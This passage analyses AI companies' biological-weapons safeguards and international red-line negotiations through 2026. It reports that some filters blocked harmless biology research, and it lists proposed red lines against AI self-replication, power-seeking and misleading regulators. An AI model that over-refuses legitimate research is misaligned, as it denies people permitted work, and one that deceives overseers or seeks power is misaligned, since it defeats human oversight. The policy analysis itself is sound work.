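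In August OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, again without definitive evidence. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it released that month, had reached an early-warning level for help with CBRN weapons, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

### Was it reasonable to act this early?

If the agent scored much like o3, it is fair to ask why OpenAI had not applied the same safeguards to o3, or why it applied them to the agent at all. OpenAI's answer, that improvements had accumulated, is reasonable because a line has to be drawn somewhere in a gradual process. But the same answer would have justified acting one model earlier or later. The decision to act in July 2025 therefore depended on OpenAI's judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate as well as on the test scores.

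Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote the rules, ran or commissioned most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed an ASL-3 model. It dropped the promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released such a model, and critics accused it of backing out of a commitment. Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that it was more practical to review all of them at each upgrade. The same revision added a threshold above ASL-3, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May, Anthropic said it was confident that Opus 4 was far from posing that danger, though it called its work on the danger "still preliminary".

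Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May, eight days before the release, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by using stolen weights. That is plausible, but Anthropic was able to relax the standard just before it first applied, so the standard did not bind the company as a law would.

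A rule also doesn't guarantee that the company follows it everywhere. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors during an eleven-month period, and it downgraded the verdict it had given in February, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

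The safeguards sometimes block harmless work by biologists. OpenAI accepted this when it tuned its system to catch as much dangerous material as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its second monitor caught about 84% of the material it was supposed to block, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. Most users would not see these error rates, because ordinary conversations are easier to classify, but vaccine researchers often ask the kind of borderline questions used in the test. A year later, Anthropic cut biology blocks on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that the original filters had blocked a lot of harmless biology work.

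The main argument for acting early is that leaving out necessary safeguards could be much worse than adding unnecessary ones. A company that adds safeguards it did not need frustrates some researchers but can loosen the filters later, as Anthropic did. It may not be able to undo the harm from leaving out safeguards it did need. Anthropic classed AI-assisted biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact" events and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. Safeguards also take practice, and a company that waits for proof has to build them while the dangerous model is already in use.

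This argument needs limits, because almost any restriction looks worthwhile compared with a possible pandemic. It supports the 2025 safeguards because they were fairly narrow, the companies could reverse them, and vetted researchers could ask for exemptions. It would be a much weaker argument for keeping AI away from biology in general.

### Research that might have been legitimate

The 2025 rules focused on novices, but the cases Anthropic reported the next year involved scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described activity the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological research. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for work that could have made a virus more harmful. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*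 that Anthropic refused, partly because it believed a military institute would carry out the work.

Anthropic could not tell whether the research was meant for a weapon or a vaccine. It banned the accounts because missing a real threat could have severe consequences, and it did not name the researchers or their countries. The scientists had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised what they were doing. This is suspicious, although people in a country where Claude is unavailable would have a reason to hide even harmless work. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic thinks some actors deliberately use the overlap between harmless and harmful biology to keep "plausible deniability".

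Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz that they were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic did not go that far. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The cases suggest that scientists with worrying projects want AI's help, but they are weaker evidence that the help made a difference.

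Thresholds that concern only novices have a weakness, because they don't cover the help a model might give experts. Anthropic said it had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at beginners because those models were "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the company "cannot make that same assurance" for current models and therefore restricts a wider range of biological questions on them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that companies were making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A filter aimed at beginners can leave most professional biology alone, but to restrict experts a company has to judge the purpose of real research. It has no public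 mandate to do that and, in these cases, not enough information.

### The rules in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches a separate threshold, for new weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic promises protections for these models that are at least as strong and apply to more kinds of use.

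The larger change is in what Anthropic will do if its competitors don't follow. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, but says it cannot promise to meet all of these recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would determine the pace of development. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but the most demanding standards are now recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic promises to meet only in certain circumstances.

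GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also warned that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new public risk reports still depend largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (October 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an internal system that finds weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

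OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework and has also applied its July 2025 reasoning to cyberattacks. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the framework's highest level for this risk, Critical.

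## Did the 2025 safeguards change the debate on international red lines?

Company rules bind only the companies that write them, and the companies can rewrite them. This is one of the main reasons campaigners and some governments want international limits. But they wanted such limits well before May 2025, so the new safeguards may not have caused the attention that red lines received after that date.

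### What scientists and ministers had already proposed

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement set five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their designers and regulators about these dangers. The line on weapons ruled out any system that would substantially increase someone's ability to design them, which is close to the concept of uplift.

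Two months later, governments met in Seoul for the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could reduce it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring its risk below the threshold. Separately, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

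Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies in late 2023, so their idea of a threshold may well have shaped what companies and ministers later agreed in Seoul. If so, these policies influenced the debate a year before either company treated a model as though it might have crossed its threshold for biological weapons.

### The Global Call and President Trump's proposal

On 22 September 2025, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the first signatories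 included more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, among them ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, signed as individuals.

The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Engineered pandemics come first in their list of dangers, ahead of disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. But biological weapons are much less prominent in the campaign's answers to common questions, which give ten examples of possible red lines without endorsing any. One would stop developers from deploying any system that would "facilitate" work on weapons of mass destruction or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The organisers specify three capabilities in their example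 on cyberattacks, but none in this one. This is a problem because "facilitate" is a very low bar. No government would ban a model for explaining undergraduate biology well, even though that makes weapons development slightly easier.

The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The system would check whether governments were obeying an existing ban on weapons, not set a red line on AI. But a day later, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

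Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, wrote a speech for a UN committee that October, *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025). She said AI could find unusual patterns in data on research and production, but could not replace political will, declarations by governments or visits to sites. She also wanted governments to decide what verification was for before they chose the tools. That seems the right order, since the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and better pattern-finding won't establish which one a government intends to make.

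### What the company decisions influenced

The best evidence that the 2025 decisions had any influence comes from the campaign's own material. Its press release supported the demand for urgent action by noting that developers "indicate their latest models are approaching dangerous capability thresholds". In website answers revised in 2026, the campaign describes the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as red lines that companies have begun to put into practice. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also cites the companies' own assessments of biological misuse as a reason for governments to act in 2026. By its account, these range from "medium" for Anthropic to "high" for OpenAI.

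This influence is documented, but the organisers overstated how certain the companies' findings were. On the campaign's website, they presented the companies' precautions as ratings of how dangerous the models are. OpenAI had treated its model as High capability without definitive evidence that it was, and Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections.

The organisers also didn't adopt the companies' thresholds. Their example on weapons doesn't mention novices or a comparison with other resources. It closely follows the Beijing statement, which is eighteen months older than the campaign. Some of the political support they list is older still. Pope Francis, whom they count among the leaders who have backed binding limits, called for a treaty on AI in 2023 and died five months before the campaign began.

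An effect on governments is harder to find. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments "cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, he was responding to the executives' warnings about AI in general, and he did not cite what their companies had done in 2025. The American position had barely changed in a year, and Kratsios again rejected any "new global governance structure" at the same meeting.

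Amodei asked the council for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing them. The agreement would add little to the BWC's existing ban. Verification and testing standards matter more, because governments still have no agreed test of whether a model is dangerous.

### A trigger for safeguards is not a ban

The 2025 decisions gave governments wording they could use for a threshold and an example of acting on one under uncertainty. However, the companies' thresholds mostly determine which safeguards a model needs. For example, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, it added them and released the model.

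The effect of a treaty banning the release of any model above Anthropic's threshold would have depended on who bore the burden of proof. If developers bore it, as they did under Anthropic's rule, Opus 4 would have been illegal, and so probably would many of the leading models since. If governments had to prove the danger first, the ban might have covered nothing, because the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. Acting on suspicion is much harder to defend when it keeps a useful model from everyone than when it leads to a filter that the company can loosen later.

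Some company rules come closer to a ban. The Seoul promise commits developers not to deploy a model whose risks they can't reduce. OpenAI's rule for the highest level of cyberattack capability, which the campaign quotes, requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But both are conditional, and each company decides whether it has met the condition.

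Governments could also make the companies' practice compulsory by agreeing on a threshold above which every developer must apply safeguards. The campaign's organisers seem open to this, since they want governments to harmonise and strengthen the companies' definitions. No government has accepted this much so far, though it is weaker than the outright prohibition most people imagine when they hear "red line".

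### Open-weight models

A rule of this kind would work badly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The classifiers and account bans of 2025 work only if the company runs the model on its own computers, and protecting weights from theft is pointless if the company publishes them. Developers of these models can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse, but they can do little after release.

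For these developers, a duty to apply safeguards like Anthropic's would therefore amount to a ban on publishing any model above the threshold. It would also affect some countries more than others. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, China has been courting other governments with open-source AI. Its leaders could easily see such a rule as an American attempt to shut out a competitor. A red line that exempted open models would be easier to agree on, but an attacker could then use one of those models. Not all Chinese developers are hostile to the idea, though. Z.ai, which publishes model weights, has signed the Global Call.

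Chatbots are also only part of the problem. In August 2026, RAND published a report with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Owens (2026) reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, was more concerned about open-source biological tools and data, many of them from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary ones. Guerra wanted tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the riskiest data. A red line written for chatbot companies would not cover these biological tools.

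### Should governments negotiate a limit?

The campaigners mainly argue that voluntary pledges don't hold when companies compete. Anthropic provided good evidence for this in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to meet its strictest standards regardless of what its rivals did. The campaigners want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent oversight body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that governments negotiated the BWC during the Cold War. That shows rivals can agree on a ban, but the BWC has no verification body, so it isn't evidence that they can enforce one. Nuclear inspectors can also measure uranium, whereas experts who ran careful tests on AI models still disagreed about what the results meant.

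James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, thinks that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that the nuclear treaties became possible because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. Today's leaders, he says, share no such view of AI. He expects China to enter talks only if it thinks they could slow the United States down, and he doubts that the UN, with so many members, is the right place to start.

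Lewis also argues that AI leaves the main deterrents intact, because better-designed biological weapons would still be unpredictable, hard to deploy and liable to infect the attacker's own side. This argument is fairly strong for states, which have populations to protect and can expect retaliation, but weaker for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to cause mass death and failed for other reasons. Lewis also understates how often people have tried to use these weapons, because he overlooks the 2001 letter attacks that killed five people in the United States. His claim that the weapons are easy to make is hard to reconcile with the laboratory trial, in which about 6% of novices completed the core tasks.

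The deterrents may not be enough even for states. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, agrees that biological weapons have doubtful military value, but he draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that leaders respond to what they think a rival intends and usually assume the worst. American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping China away from a technology that some of them think could end humanity. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States would use its lead for weapons, and start or expand a programme of their own. American leaders could make the same mistake about China.

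Paxton offers no evidence that this has happened, so the warning is theoretical. It does suggest that governments can use talks to reassure each other about their intentions before they know how capable the models are. It also suggests that reports of misuse can do harm. In September 2026, Anthropic described suspicious research by scientists but could not tell whether they were working on a weapon. A rival government might read such a report with less caution than Anthropic used in writing it.

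Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity policy in the Biden White House, has made a more modest proposal. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that governments should prepare for AI by choosing observable triggers and pairing each with an action, as White House officials had done for bird flu. When they learned in 2023 that the virus had infected two members of a family in Cambodia, they did not alert the president, because they had already agreed that the trigger for doing so would be sustained spread between people, and there was no sign of it.

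| What Panjabi would watch for | What it should lead to |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent experts test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed genetic sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and tracing |
| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Suppliers and automated laboratories expand their screening |

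These triggers are better than most test scores because they concern what people can do in a laboratory. The first and third are close to what the laboratory trial measured, so researchers know roughly how to look for them. But governments would act too late if they waited for the triggers, because some of the actions are needed to detect them. Independent testing is one of the main ways to discover that a novice has received this kind of help, and without tracing nobody would know that AI designed a sequence. Panjabi's list is therefore a good argument for taking these steps now. Governments could also take most of them at home without a treaty.

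Panjabi objects that current American policy still lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. On 6 October 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi notes that the accord leaves the companies largely responsible for designing the safeguards.

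Others would rather strengthen the existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover the full range of current biological threats, from AI-enabled risks to attacks on agriculture. This approach doesn't require governments to decide how capable a model is, since the ban applies whatever tools someone used. But the BWC binds governments and gives nobody the power to test an AI model or stop its release.

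### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a further exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that experts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought the steps were useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that there was no formal agreement on AI.

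An incident channel could help in a biological emergency, for example if one government learned that someone in the other country was misusing a model. But two days before the next summit, there was still no public explanation of who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also doesn't limit what anyone may build or release, since it is only for reporting trouble.

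The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had larger hopes for the November dialogue and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could matter more for biological weapons than another declaration, because there is no shared test for whether a model exceeds a capability limit.

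Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Bessent said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention biological weapons. Neither government appears to have published a separate account of the dialogue, so it isn't clear whether they exchanged any testing methods. Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. Its main points, as listed in Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace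 declaration* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war.

The Shenzhen talks are some evidence against Lewis's claim in August that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, but they don't resolve his main objection. The two leaders found common ground on military decisions, where each can see the danger of a machine starting a war. There is no public sign that they see the biological danger in the same way.

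Negotiations on the BWC have been slow for older reasons. A working group has spent four years preparing recommendations on seven subjects, including verification and new technology, for a review conference in 2027. At its August session, governments made progress on a body to review scientific developments but still disagreed about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers. The last five days of negotiation opened in Geneva on 7 December with a warning from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

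No binding international red line limits AI models' capabilities in biology. The BWC prohibits biological weapons made with AI, as it does all others. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Global Call's organisers had hoped that by the end of 2026 governments would at least pass a UN resolution inviting negotiations on red lines, or launch them with a joint ministerial statement. Either step would only have begun work on a treaty.
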